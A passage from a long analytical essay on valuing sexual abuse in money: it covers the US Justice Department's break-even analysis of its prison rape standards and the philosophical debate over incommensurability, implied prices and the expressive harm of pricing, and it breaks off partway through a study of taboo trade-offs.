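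The department still included nothing for mental health care in these categories, because no commenter had shown that the average victim would need it. Miller's study could not have shown it either, because, as Miller had told the department, it assigned all spending on mental health care after sexual violence to victims of rape or attempted rape. The $600 is therefore the weakest figure in the assessment, although it has almost no effect on the total.

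The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reviewed the draft and found that the department gave reasons or evidence for many of its assumptions but that a few were arbitrary. The clearest examples were the one-fifth rule and the $375 figure for sex with staff, and the department later dropped both.

### The break-even calculation

The department used break-even analysis: it calculated how much abuse the standards would have to prevent for their benefits to equal their cost of $468.5 million a year. It did not estimate how much abuse they would actually prevent.

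The department valued eliminating all sexual abuse in prisons at about $20.6 billion a year, so preventing 1% of it would be worth $206.4 million. Compliance with the standards in prisons would cost $64.9 million, so they would break even if they prevented 0.31% of the abuse, or 282 victims out of 89,700. The department repeated the calculation for jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, and for juvenile facilities.

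| Type of facility | Annual cost | Value of preventing 1% of abuse | Reduction needed | Fewer victims needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $64.9 million | $206.4 million | about 0.3% | 282 |
| Jails | $163.4 million | $260.1 million | about 0.6% | 686 |
| Juvenile facilities | $131.9 million | $52.4 million | about 2.5% | 266 |
| Police and court lockups | $95.5 million | unknown | unknown | 385 |
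| Community confinement | $12.8 million | unknown | unknown | 52 |
| **Total** | **$468.5 million** | | | **1,671** |

The department compared the 1,671 with its estimate that more than 209,400 people had suffered sexual abuse in custody in 2008. That estimate excludes lockups and community facilities, because nobody had reliable data on abuse there, but 437 of the 1,671 would have to come from them. The remaining 1,234 are about 0.6% of the 209,400.

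Other assumptions would not have changed the conclusion much. When the department combined its two pricing methods with three estimates of how common abuse was, the number of people the standards would have to spare from abuse to break even ranged only from 1,667 to 2,329. Compliance in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities would cost about $360 million a year. If the standards spared 10% of victims there, or about 20,900 people, they would break even at about $17,200 per victim. In that case, someone who thought the department's prices were more than ten times too high could still think the standards worth adopting.

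The kind of abuse prevented matters more. The total of 1,671 is based on the assumption that the standards would reduce grave and less grave abuse by the same proportion. If they prevented only the gravest abuse of adults, preventing fewer than 1,000 cases a year would cover the whole cost. If they prevented only incidents that the department valued at $600, they would have to prevent about 780,000 a year, several times the total number of victims.

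The calculation also doesn't show whether the standards work. A state juvenile justice agency told the department that no known data could predict how much abuse the standards would prevent. The department conceded that this might be true, but replied that nobody had shown such a modest reduction to be unreasonable. This was a weak reply, because the department had to justify its own rule. A reduction of under 1% in prisons and jails was easy to believe in because of common sense about supervision and training, but the prices placed on abuse provided no evidence for it.

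The $468.5 million estimate assumed full compliance, but the Act let the department impose the standards only on federal facilities. States that did not comply would lose 5% of certain federal grants, and counties, cities and private operators faced no equivalent penalty. The department expected actual spending to be well below the estimate, in which case the standards would also prevent less abuse.

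### Benefits the department could not price

The department described some of the most important benefits in words rather than numbers. Prisoners who would never have been abused would fear it less, and so would their families. Staff would work in safer buildings. Released prisoners would spread fewer infections and might commit fewer crimes. The Supreme Court had held that officials violate the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment if they are deliberately indifferent to a substantial risk of sexual assault, and the department wrote that the dignity and equality behind such rights "stand paramount" among the benefits it could not quantify.

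The department then claimed that counting these benefits would substantially lower the break-even point. That is probably true, but it gave no indication of how much lower. When a think tank complained that the department had underestimated the unpriced benefits, the department answered that nobody could underestimate something that cannot be quantified. This is a poor argument, because a minister who treats a serious harm as trivial has underestimated it, whether or not anyone can put a number on it.

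Some commenters wanted the department to count the compensation that prisons would no longer have to pay to victims. The department followed ordinary economic practice and refused, because compensation moves money from a prison to a victim without making society as a whole richer or poorer. The department had already used jury awards to measure the suffering, so counting actual payments as well would have counted the same harm twice.

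### Critics and defenders

In its draft, the department admitted that pricing sexual assault "may even seem objectionable to some people". The matching passage in the final version mentions only methodological difficulties. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, found the pricing objectionable and attacked the assessment in a 2012 blog post called *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark*.

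The department made its second method easy to criticize by calling it a "willingness to accept" model and describing the result as what an average victim would accept as compensation for the injuries. Taken literally, this implies that a person might agree to be raped for the right price, when the absence of agreement is what makes it rape. The description was also inaccurate, because Miller's figures came from juries and settlements, and no researcher had asked victims what they would accept. The department could have called the $480,000 an estimate of damages without weakening its analysis.

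Rachel Bayefsky, another legal scholar, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2014 that agencies should take account of dignity by describing it specifically instead of pricing it. The department did this in part. It named particular losses of dignity, such as those victims suffer while investigators collect evidence, but did not explain how they affected its choice between weaker and stronger standards.

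Others objected to the cost. Reason's *Prison Rape Prevention* pointed out that the rule would cost $6.9 billion over fifteen years and came with no source of funding. It quoted the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, which said the rule placed a heavy burden on states in deficit and offered "little assurance of success". The break-even analysis only partly addresses this objection, because it calculates how much abuse the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost, without estimating how much it would actually prevent.

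Defenders of the pricing can argue that it helped the standards survive, and the history gives them some support. Between 2009 and 2010 the department had a large estimate of costs and none of benefits, and the standards stalled. Once it had priced abuse, it could tell prison authorities that sparing fewer than 1% of victims would justify the expense. The executive orders required an argument of this kind, and a cost of $468.5 million would have been harder to justify by saying only that rape is terrible.

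But nobody has shown that the prices decided the outcome. Congress had already ordered the department to issue standards. The department met the Act's cost test without using the prices, and by then it had cut the standards' cost to less than a tenth of what the commission's version would have cost. That reduction may have done more to get the rule through than the value placed on abuse.

The department also declined to use its prices to decide how strict the rule should be, which Posner and Sunstein would have wanted it to do. The commission's recommended standards would have cost almost $6 billion a year, or $5.5 billion more than the final ones. At the department's average of about $248,000 per adult victim, the recommended standards would have needed to spare about 22,000 more people a year to justify the extra cost, roughly a tenth of the known total. Nobody knew whether they could,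 but it was worth asking. A think tank and a human rights organisation urged the department to look for the level of strictness that would do the most good for the money. The department answered that states and counties might refuse to adopt stricter standards, or might pay for them by cutting other essential prison services.

That was a reasonable worry, given how little power the Act gave the department. It also means that officials used the prices to defend standards they had chosen largely for other reasons. If the department had taken $480,000 per victim entirely seriously, it would have had to explain in much more detail why it was not preventing so many cases of abuse.

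Prisoners have few ways to enforce the standards. *Prison Rape Elimination Act Litigation and the Perpetuation of Sexual Harm* (2015) explains that the Act gives them no right to sue under it, though both sides cite it in other lawsuits. Much of the enforcement therefore depends on outside audits. In December 2025 the department told auditors to stop checking compliance with provisions that protect transgender and intersex prisoners, while it revised the standards to fit a presidential order on sex and gender.

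## Can child sexual abuse be compared with money at all?

When the US Department of Justice raised one of its values for abuse from $375 to $160,000, it assumed that there was a correct figure. Some philosophers argue that there is none, because abuse and money are incommensurable. If they are right, no amount of data or debate could bring officials closer to a correct figure.

### What "incommensurable" means

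Some writers use "incommensurable" for two things that nobody can rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, reserves that word for things that lack a common scale, and uses "incomparable" for things that nobody can rank.

Two things can be compared only in a particular respect. Chang points out that it makes no sense to call philosophy simply better than pushpin, a children's game, without specifying a respect, such as how much understanding each gives or how relaxing each is. The question "Is abuse worse than losing £1 million?" is unclear for the same reason. A minister faces the narrower question of whether a sum would do more good spent on preventing abuse or on something else.

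Some of these questions are easy to answer without a common scale. For example, sparing 100 children from abuse is a better use of £20 million than buying new carpets for the ministry. Chang uses easy cases like this to argue that very different things can sometimes be compared. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, so the difference between music and painting cannot be what makes it hard to rank Mozart's creativity against Michelangelo's.

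Chang then imagines a row of painters, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no slight improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Similar steps would lead from new carpets to any other use of money. But arguments of this form are unreliable. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, the Cambridge economist Aldred (2002) makes a similar objection to an argument that proceeds by small increases in risk. The easy cases prove that people can compare preventing abuse with some of the things money buys, but they don't settle whether people can make the comparison in hard cases.

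Critics of pricing have good reason not to claim that preventing child sexual abuse is incomparable with everything else in the budget. If two options are incomparable, neither is better than the other, so a minister who spent the money on office carpets instead of preventing abuse would not have made a worse choice.

### Raz on refusing to sell

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that some things cannot be compared with money. Chang (2001) sets out and attacks this argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*. Her example is a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to end a close friendship. Most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks this reaction is part of being a friend, and says the same of being a husband, wife or parent.

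Raz argues that a friend who reacts this way must believe that friendship and money are incomparable. The refusal expresses a high regard for the friendship, so the friend cannot think that friendship is worse than money, or only as good. The friend cannot think it better either, because someone who did would happily buy a friendship, and people refuse to do that too. Raz concludes that only people who believe the two are incomparable are capable of having friends. In his view, someone who says that money matters more has made no mistake, but cannot be a friend to anyone.

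Part of this fits abuse very well. A parent who would consider an offer of money to let someone abuse their child has already failed as a parent, however high the price. But it does not follow that good parents must believe their child's safety and money are incomparable. Chang replies that someone can judge a friendship to be worth more than a dollar and still be a good friend. She also doubts that principle is what stops people from buying friends. Nobody can sell friendship, because it takes time and real concern for another person. If a lonely person could exchange a yacht for a life that included a friend, Chang thinks the person should accept.

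Her most damaging objection is that if a child's safety and money are incomparable, then neither ranks above the other, so calling them incomparable is a strange way to express respect for children. People who say that nothing compares with a child's safety are usually making a comparison, because they mean that it matters far more than money.

Chang therefore suggests that a close friendship can be "emphatically better" than a million dollars, meaning that it is better and would stay better however many dollars someone added. She does not claim this for every friendship. In her example, a distant and slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher is worth less than a million dollars' worth of goods. Her view is therefore weaker than what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes as the view that any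 amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. Someone who accepts Chang's view can say that sparing a child from abuse is better than any number of luxury cars, without saying the same of a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of abuse.

Raz's argument also has little bearing on public budgets, because he objects to exchanging friendship or life directly for money but accepts many indirect trade-offs. Someone who would never take cash to stop seeing a friend will move away for a better job, and people who would never take cash to let someone die will still limit what they spend on rescuing a sailor from a sunken submarine. A ministry that repairs road junctions instead of funding child protection is making an indirect trade-off, since nobody has paid it to let abuse happen.

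Raz's argument also uses "money" in a narrow sense. Chang explains that it stands for ordinary consumer goods, such as cars and cruises, and excludes money that would pay for a parent's life-saving operation. Public budgets pay for many such operations, so a minister choosing between child protection and a hospital is comparing two things that Raz would refuse to exchange for money.

### The small-improvement argument

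A different argument challenges the idea that two options must be exactly equal if neither is better. The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out Chang's version, which again concerns creative genius. Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo. A slightly improved Mozart would be better than the real Mozart, but still not better than Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo cannot be exactly equal, because anything better than one of two equals must be better than the other.

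The argument also applies to the minister's choice between a programme that would spare 100 children from abuse and a set of road repairs that would prevent eight deaths.

1. A well-informed official compares the two proposals and concludes that neither is better.
2. Engineers discover that the repairs would also prevent one broken wrist. The improved road scheme is better than the original.
3. If the original scheme and the child protection programme were exactly equal, the improved scheme would have to be better than the child protection programme.
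4. The official does not believe that one broken wrist settles the matter.
5. The original proposals were therefore not exactly equal, although neither was better.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, concludes that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this being "on a par", and gives the example of a career in accounting and one in skydiving. If the road repairs would prevent 80 deaths instead of eight, the official might have no trouble preferring them.

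Others explain the official's hesitation differently. One proposal may be better, but the official does not know which. Or "better" may be vague, like "bald", so that there is no definite answer about whether it applies in close cases. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises this second possibility and objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

Ignorance is the only one of these explanations under which there might be an exact price to discover. It surely accounts for some of the difficulty, since researchers disagree about how long the effects of abuse last. But an official who knew every consequence of both proposals would probably still hesitate between them and not let a broken wrist decide the choice. If so, more research would narrow the range of reasonable prices without reducing it to a single figure.

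### What cost-benefit analysis needs

Aldred argues that this is a serious problem for cost-benefit analysis. In his example, a new road would destroy a beautiful small wood. Someone who prefers the wood might think that a large enough sum would more than make up for its loss and that a small sum would be inadequate. A wide band of sums in between is "roughly equal" to the loss. Adding a little to one of these sums improves that sum, but does not make the road and the money together better than the wood. This person therefore does not have the unique value that cost-benefit analysis needs to discount, weight and add up.

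An analyst could use the smallest sum that clearly makes up for the loss, but Aldred replies that the largest sum that clearly fails to do so would be just as justified. The range between these two sums also varies in width from person to person. If one person gains exactly as much as another loses, the two should cancel out, but an analyst following this rule may assign them different sums and find a net gain or loss that does not exist.

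This is a good objection to using a single figure, but analysts can do the calculation at both ends of the band. Suppose an official is sure that preventing a case of abuse is worth spending £100,000, and sure that £1 million would do more good elsewhere, but is unsure about the sums in between. The table applies these two limits to programmes that would each prevent 100 cases.

| Cost of programme | Benefit at £100,000 a case | Benefit at £1 million a case | Result |
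|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £10 million | £100 million | Worth funding |
| £20 million | £10 million | £100 million | Undecided |
| £200 million | £10 million | £100 million | Not worth funding |

Aldred would add that the ends of the band are vague too. This is true, but it affects only programmes near those ends. It is undecided whether the £20 million child protection programme is worth its cost, and an analyst who reported a precise net benefit for it would hide that from the minister.

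Even when a loss is finite, there may be no sum of money that makes up for it. Aldred shows this with the formula *v = a − b/(c + Y)*, where *v* is a person's well-being, *Y* is income, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. If *a* is 100, *b* is 1,000,000 and *c* is 10,000, someone with an income of £30,000 has a well-being of 100 − 1,000,000/40,000, or 75. At £90,000 it is 90, and at £990,000 it is 99. More money always raises this person's well-being, but never by more than 25 points in total. If abuse lowers it by 40 points, no payment can make up for the loss.

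The loss is still only 40 points, and preventing it might matter less than preventing two losses of 30. Aldred quotes the philosopher John Broome, who imagined compensating people with roses. No quantity of roses would make up for a major loss, so every major loss would seem infinite, but only because roses are a poor measure of large losses. Broome thinks money is better than roses but still inadequate for measuring life and death. It is probably inadequate for measuring abuse too. A victim who says that no sum could make up for the abuse may be right, but a government may still have to weigh preventing abuse against preventing other grave harms.

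### Adler's and Craswell's defences

The American law professor Matthew Adler defends cost-benefit analysis in *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis* (1998), but he concedes that a policy is not good just because its benefits in money exceed its costs. Suppose a factory's smoke reddens the sunset for rich people far away and damages the lungs of poor people nearby. The factory could pass the test if the rich would pay enough for the view. Adler argues that officials may still do better by following the method than by relying on their own moral judgement, because they know too little about what morality requires and sometimes have other aims. Outsiders can also check a calculation more easily than an official's conscience. Money is a better measure than other goods, such as roses or corned beef, he says, because it is useful for almost any way of life and many of the things people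 want already have prices.

Huang (1998) reports in *Dangers of Monetary Commensurability* that Adler examined several kinds of incommensurability and found only one that might rule out an otherwise justified use of cost-benefit reasoning. That kind would rule it out if people could not be good parents or friends without believing that their children and friends are incommensurable with money. Adler regarded this as an unproven claim about psychology. When Chang pressed him on incomparability at a symposium, he answered that it does not by itself give officials a reason to avoid using a scale.

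He is right that officials who follow a scale cannot pick the worse of two incomparable options, since neither is worse. But the scale can still lead them to pick the worse option when one really is better. For example, an official who values a case of abuse at $375 will reject programmes that are obviously worth funding.

According to Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), Adler's new book questions the method's use for rules that reduce deaths and proposes a framework that takes account of how policies affect people who are worse off. This new doubt is consistent with his earlier defence, which depended on whether the method helps officials make better decisions.

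Richard Craswell, in *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law* (1998), argues that people should ask what a scale is for. Anyone can rank a mountain gorge and cheap electricity alphabetically, but that ranking is no reason to build a dam. He adds that every description leaves something out, but the omission matters only if it undermines the reason for a decision.

Craswell's test shows when a figure for abuse is good enough. QALYs largely miss the betrayal a child feels when abused by a parent. If two programmes would protect children from the same kind of abuse, this omission affects both equally and does not change which is better. But it understates the value of child protection when the alternative is road repairs. A unit cost may therefore be adequate for choosing between abuse programmes but misleading for setting their budget.

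Craswell also complains that critics have not offered a sound and fully developed alternative for decisions that help some people and harm others. According to Huang, the philosopher Alan Strudler replied that policy may have no single correct procedure. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, offers two options to analysts who accept that costs and benefits are often incommensurable. They can replace the single measure with several, or keep the usual measure despite its limits. With several measures, a minister could at least see that one proposal prevents more abuse and the other prevents more deaths, but would still have to choose between them.

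### Can money capture part of the value?

Another American law professor, Arden Rowell, argues in *Partial Valuation in Cost–Benefit Analysis* (2012) that officials can put a monetary value on something without claiming that it is equal to money. Someone might pay $5 to wake up to birdsong. Rowell calls the $5 a "partial valuation" because it does not express everything the birdsong means to that person. But it does show how much money the person would give up for it, which is what an official deciding how much to spend needs to know.

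Rowell applies this to a proposed American rule that would in effect require reversing cameras in new cars. Reversing vehicles killed an estimated 292 people a year, 44% of them children under five, and the driver was often the child's own parent. The road safety regulator expected the rule to cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year and save 95 to 112 lives. That came to $11.8 million or $19.7 million per life, depending on the discount rate, but the regulator valued a life saved at $6.1 million. It tentatively approved the rule anyway, because of benefits it said nobody could monetise. These included the special value people place on children's lives, and sparing parents the experience of killing their own child.

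Rowell agrees that no sum of money is equivalent to killing one's own child. But people would pay something to avoid it, and she argues that calling this benefit impossible to monetise amounts to assuming they would pay nothing. The regulator had itself cited a study that found people would pay $12 million to $15 million to prevent a child's death and $6 million to $10 million to prevent an adult's.

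Those figures would have strengthened the case for the rule, but probably not enough for it to pass a cost-benefit test. If 44% of the lives saved were young children's, the average value per life would be between $8.6 million and $12.2 million. The rule would pass only near the top of that range and at the lower discount rate. What parents would pay to avoid causing the death themselves might have made up the difference, but the regulator had no estimate of it.

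Rowell also concludes that if a benefit has no monetary value, it cannot justify spending any extra money within a cost-benefit analysis. She compares the regulator to parents who would pay at most $25 to enter their child in a science fair. If the fee is $50, they should refuse, however much time they would also have been willing to give.

Rachel Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (2014), replies that Rowell has confused two kinds of refusal. Someone who refuses to think of dignity in terms of money may still be willing to spend a great deal to protect it. Bayefsky accepts that officials must sometimes decide whether protecting dignity is worth a certain cost, but wants them to weigh it against that cost without giving it a price. If they decide that the cost is too high, this approach lets them recognise a "moral remainder", something of value that they have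 given up and that the money saved does not replace, whereas the price in an ordinary purchase is supposed to cover everything.

Bayefsky argues that pricing dignity is a "mismeasurement", because it gives dignity the wrong kind of value even if the amount is generous. This objection seems too strong against Rowell, who says openly that the $5 leaves out part of the birdsong's value. An official can use a partial valuation and still regret what the budget could not protect. But Bayefsky is right that a benefit without a dollar value need not count as zero. The science fair example works only because the parents have already decided that $25 is their limit. The regulator's $6.1 million was a general figure for any death, and nobody had asked what people would pay to prevent these particular deaths.

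Posner and Sunstein note that the government's 2014 final rule cited parents' desire to protect their children without putting a price on it. Rowell also reports that another lawyer, Melissa Luttrell, agrees that many such benefits have a partial price in theory but thinks that research to find it would often cost too much and delay urgent rules. For abuse, a break-even calculation is often better because it does not require years of surveys first.

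### Counting what other people would pay

Posner and Sunstein want analysts to count the moral commitments of people a policy does not directly affect. They imagine John, who cares so much about dolphins that he suffers when they do. John's distress is a real loss of welfare, and they argue that the best available measure of it is what he would pay to protect the dolphins. Many people feel far more strongly about child abuse than John does about dolphins. An analyst who followed this proposal would count both the value of the harm to the children and what these people would pay to prevent it.

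John's payment measures what happens to John, so this position is compatible with Cass Sunstein's earlier claim, in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), that people do not assess human goods along a single metric. Posner and Sunstein say that sparing bystanders distress is not the main reason to protect moral values, and they admit that their proposal is "jarring", since people do not usually settle moral questions by asking who would pay.

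The most serious objection is that a moral conviction is not a preference, such as a taste for tea over coffee. A person who believes that child abuse is wrong is making a claim about what adults may do to children, and would think it just as wrong if nobody else minded. The strength of that claim does not depend on how much the person can afford to pay or how upset they feel.

Posner and Sunstein accept part of this. They say that if someone would pay to protect dolphins purely on principle, and would not suffer if the dolphins did, that payment should not count. This fits their aim of measuring welfare, but it has the odd result that a calm person who firmly believes abuse is wrong adds nothing to the total, while someone who finds the subject very distressing adds a lot. It would also be hard to tell the two apart in a survey, because both might offer £50.

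Counting bystanders' feelings also makes the total depend on whom the public cares about. Abuse of a child whose case moves the country would be assigned a higher cost than the same abuse of a child in custody whom most people prefer to forget. The Justice Department rejected a discount of this kind when it valued the abuse of prisoners. Posner and Sunstein also recognise that people may pay for commitments that are exclusionary or even sadistic, so their method needs limits on which commitments count. Analysts can reasonably include the distress of families and neighbours as an extra cost of abuse, but they should not use it to decide how much the abuse itself matters.

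### Does every budget already imply a price?

People who refuse to put a monetary value on abuse are often told that they do so anyway. A government with limited money must stop funding prevention at some point, and that point supposedly shows how much it thinks preventing a case is worth.

Suppose a government refuses a programme that would prevent one case of abuse for every £50,000 and funds another that prevents one for every £500,000. If the cheaper programme can expand at the same cost per case, moving £500,000 to it would prevent ten cases instead of one, so the government's choice leaves nine more children to suffer abuse. Someone who believes that abuse and money cannot be compared at all should still object, because the argument only requires counting children.

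Officials might reasonably argue that the expensive programme protects children in state care, to whom the government owes a special duty, or that the evidence for the cheaper one is weaker. If so, they should say publicly that they don't think the two programmes offer the same benefit. Without such a reason, the government should be consistent across programmes that prevent the same harm.

A government that did this would end up with a cut-off. Its budget might pay for every programme that prevents a case for £200,000 or less, and for nothing more expensive. The cut-off would depend on how much money was available and what the programmes cost, so it would not be the value of sparing a child from abuse. If Parliament doubled the budget, the cut-off might rise to £300,000, although abuse would be no worse than before.

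An exchange rate between preventing abuse and unrelated goods is even harder to get. Suppose the same government funds road repairs up to a cut-off of £2 million per death prevented. Dividing that by its cut-off of £200,000 per case of abuse prevented suggests that it regards one death as equivalent to ten cases of abuse. But moving £2 million from child protection to roads would prevent one more death and leave ten more children to suffer abuse, and moving it the other way would do the reverse. Neither change prevents more of both harms, so consistency does not require either. If the government had divided its money differently, the ratio might have been five to one or twenty to one, without any more waste.

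Aldred thinks that inferring a price from a past decision is harmless until someone applies the figure to another decision. If a government approves a project that brings £2.5 million in benefits and causes five deaths, an analyst may infer that it valued each life at less than £500,000. But the people affected by the project may never have supported it, and a new government has no duty to repeat an old one's judgement. At the symposium that Huang describes, Craswell similarly said that an observer can learn little about one choice from another unless people choose in much the same way whatever the context.

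The economist Michael Jones-Lee, whom Aldred quotes, found that British decisions implied very different values per life. The government's refusal to require child-proof medicine containers implied a value of less than £1,000, while safety standards for high-rise flats implied more than £20 million. Aldred replies that the circumstances differed, since child-proof lids are a nuisance to millions of adults and difficult for some disabled people to open. That may explain part of the gap, but it is very hard to justify a difference of more than 20,000 times on those grounds. Both measures prevent deaths, so the case for consistency applies fully to them.

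The implied-price argument is therefore strong when officials compare ways of preventing the same harm, but weak when they compare preventing abuse with funding roads or museums. Even then, the public can use the cut-off to question spending decisions. A minister who rejects a programme that would prevent a case of abuse for £210,000 should be able to say what the money will do instead, and why that matters more.

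## Does putting a price on abuse do harm in itself?

A government could have a defensible figure for the value of preventing a case of abuse and still do wrong by using it. Some critics argue, mainly on moral grounds, that pricing abuse expresses a wrong attitude to victims and insults them, whatever the consequences. Others predict that people who get used to seeing a price on abuse will take it less seriously and change their behaviour. That prediction needs evidence, and psychologists and economists have run some relevant experiments.

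### Different ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains how putting a price on something can be insulting. She argues that people value things in different ways, as well as to different degrees. Someone may use a hammer, appreciate a painting, respect a stranger and love a child, and each attitude calls for different conduct. A person who values a thing only for its use will swap it for anything that does the job equally well. Anderson thinks this is a proper way to value most things in shops, but not people.

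In her view, an action can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses, even if its results are good. Suppose a guest leaves £50 on the table after dinner at a friend's house. The friend is £50 richer but has good reason to be offended, because the guest has treated the friend's home as a restaurant.

Anderson also objects to inferring the value of safety from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Workers who take such jobs to support their families are acting out of duty, so their wages don't show how much they value their own lives. Kelman, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 1981 critique of how American regulators used the method, adds that these wages reflect the choices of people who have few options or an unusual taste for risk. He also thinks citizens may want their government to meet a higher standard than they meet themselves. For example, a person may show racial prejudice in private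 and still support laws against discrimination. If so, even an accurate measure of what parents pay for their children's safety would not settle how much the public should spend on it.

Kelman's main complaint is that pricing something takes away the chance to say it is "not for sale". People who say this show others how much they value the thing, and they settle the question once and for all. He imagines people constantly having to consider how much money they would sell their vote for. He thinks some would start to wonder, in weak moments, whether the vote was worth so much.

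The economist Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, the law professor who attacked the US prison rule, developed a similar argument in *Priceless* (2004). They hold that nobody can meaningfully put a price on life, health or nature. They consider market values an especially poor guide when one person hurts another, or when those who pay for a harmful activity have no relationship with those it injures. They want officials to look at the costs and the harms together, without converting one into the other, and to give weight to fairness and precaution, but they do not conclude that society should spend without limit. They agree that cost-benefit analyses tend to leave out unpriced benefits, but they blame the method for this.

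Calling a child priceless is a good reply to someone who offers money for one, but it is less help in setting a budget, because ambulances, cancer wards and child protection all protect something priceless. Ackerman and Heinzerling would leave the choice between them to the minister's judgement. But if the minister rejects a prevention programme as too expensive, the same children go unprotected whether the decision came from judgement or calculation, so it is hard to see why only the calculation should insult them.

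### Richard Posner on rape, and Radin's reply

Economic language about sexual violence can be insulting, and the best-known example comes from Richard Posner, an American judge and the father of the Posner who wrote with Sunstein. He helped found the "law and economics" movement. Its central proposal, according to The American Prospect, is to treat wealth as a fair proxy for well-being, because money follows free exchange, and to design the law to produce as much wealth as possible.

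Posner built a theory of crime on this basis in the 1980s. When two people agree to an exchange, their agreement is evidence that both expect to gain. Theft and rape bypass agreement, so they provide no such evidence, and Posner concluded that the law should deter them with punishment instead of letting offenders pay compensation and carry on. He then considered a rapist who wants coercion for its own sake and so could never get what he wants by consent. Posner thought there was only a weak argument for counting this man's gain in his favour, because women would have to spend heavily on protecting themselves if the law allowed rape. He also wrote that preventing rape "is essential to protect the marriage market" and to secure property rights in women's persons.

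Posner therefore wanted rape to be a serious crime, and he never proposed a fee for it. He was trying to show that economics could explain laws that almost everyone already supports.

In *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1987) objects to the explanation. She accepts that careless analysts might underestimate the victim's losses, but thinks the language would be wrong even if they got the number right. A person can exchange a car for its value in money and be no worse off, but she argues that control over one's own body is part of who someone is, and nobody can hand it over and remain the same person. Valuing it in money is therefore close to valuing the person in money. She also fears that people who think of bodily control as a possession will find its loss easier to accept.

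Radin's most damaging objection is that weighing harm to the victim against benefits to the rapist already assumes that rape benefits rapists. She thinks only an inferior idea of a good human life would allow that assumption. Kelman makes the related point that rape would be impermissible even if the rapist gained enormous happiness and the victim suffered only minor displeasure. Posner reached the right verdict for a bad reason, because his argument depends on marriage and rape would be just as wrong if marriage did not exist.

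This criticism applies much less to the official figures. Neither the US Department of Justice nor the researchers who estimated the cost of child sexual abuse subtracted anything for satisfaction that abusers might get. The Kaldor-Hicks test, read literally, counts everyone's gains, so analysts who leave out the abuser's gain have made a moral judgement before they start calculating. That judgement is correct, and it shows that they do not treat abuse as an ordinary transaction.

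Radin would not be fully satisfied, since she defines "commodification" broadly enough to include evaluating human dealings by monetary cost-benefit analysis. But she also says that in a world of unequal power it may be "better to commodify incompletely than not to commodify at all". Compensation is a plausible example, because if courts refused out of respect to put a sum on abuse, the institutions that failed victims would keep money that the victims would otherwise receive.

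### A figure is not an offer

Defenders of pricing reply that putting a figure in an impact assessment does not put anything up for sale. The Home Office's reporting law breaks even at a value of £98,000 per offence, but nobody could buy permission to commit an offence by paying that sum. *No Money Allowed* (2022), an American law article, describes the usual "corruption" objection as the claim that market trading in the body degrades the people who trade and society at large.

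Most of Kelman's examples involve actual sales. He mentions praise that someone has paid for, prostitution, and a retired economist who complained of having no friends and was advised to buy one. He links them to cost-benefit analysis by saying that pricing a thing "in effect" brings it into the market. This is false for a unit cost, which creates no buyer or seller.

This reply does not defeat Anderson's objection, because an official can express a bad attitude without selling anything. The Justice Department did so when it described its $480,000 figure as a sum that victims would accept. The attitude officials express by using a figure therefore depends heavily on how they describe it and what they use it for. The expressive objection is a strong reason to reject some ways of pricing abuse, but it does not rule out all of them.

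Leaving a harm without a price can also express contempt. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer's *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985) describes an 1896 case in which parents sued a railway company in Georgia over the death of their two-year-old son. Because the boy was too young to earn anything and the court put no price on his life itself, it allowed his parents little more than burial costs.

Victims' advocates have often decided that figures help them. The NSPCC, Rape Crisis England & Wales and campaigners against prison rape all supported efforts to count the cost of abuse or the benefits of preventing it. Advocates seeking more money for prevention and support can use such estimates to argue that inaction is expensive too.

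Their example makes it hard to claim that every figure is an insult. But a charity that needs money from a finance ministry has to use arguments the ministry will accept, even if the charity dislikes them. Charities also do not speak for every survivor. Anderson, Kelman and Radin argue about what a price expresses without asking survivors how they interpret it, and survivors might well disagree.

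### Outrage at weighing a child against money

Kelman's fear is a prediction that putting a price on a thing will lower its perceived value. He compares cost-benefit analysis to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Harvard's legal theory page *Economic Analysis Leads to Commodification* describes a broader version, in which economic vocabulary inclines people to think of almost everything as something they should be able to trade.

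In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react to "taboo trade-offs", in which someone weighs money against a sacred value, which they define as one that a community treats as infinitely important. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on other needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In other versions, Robert had one liver to allocate and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy. They also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided easily or after long thought. They combined participants' ratings of his decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

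| What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $1 million to save Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the $1 million on other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Gave the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Gave the only liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

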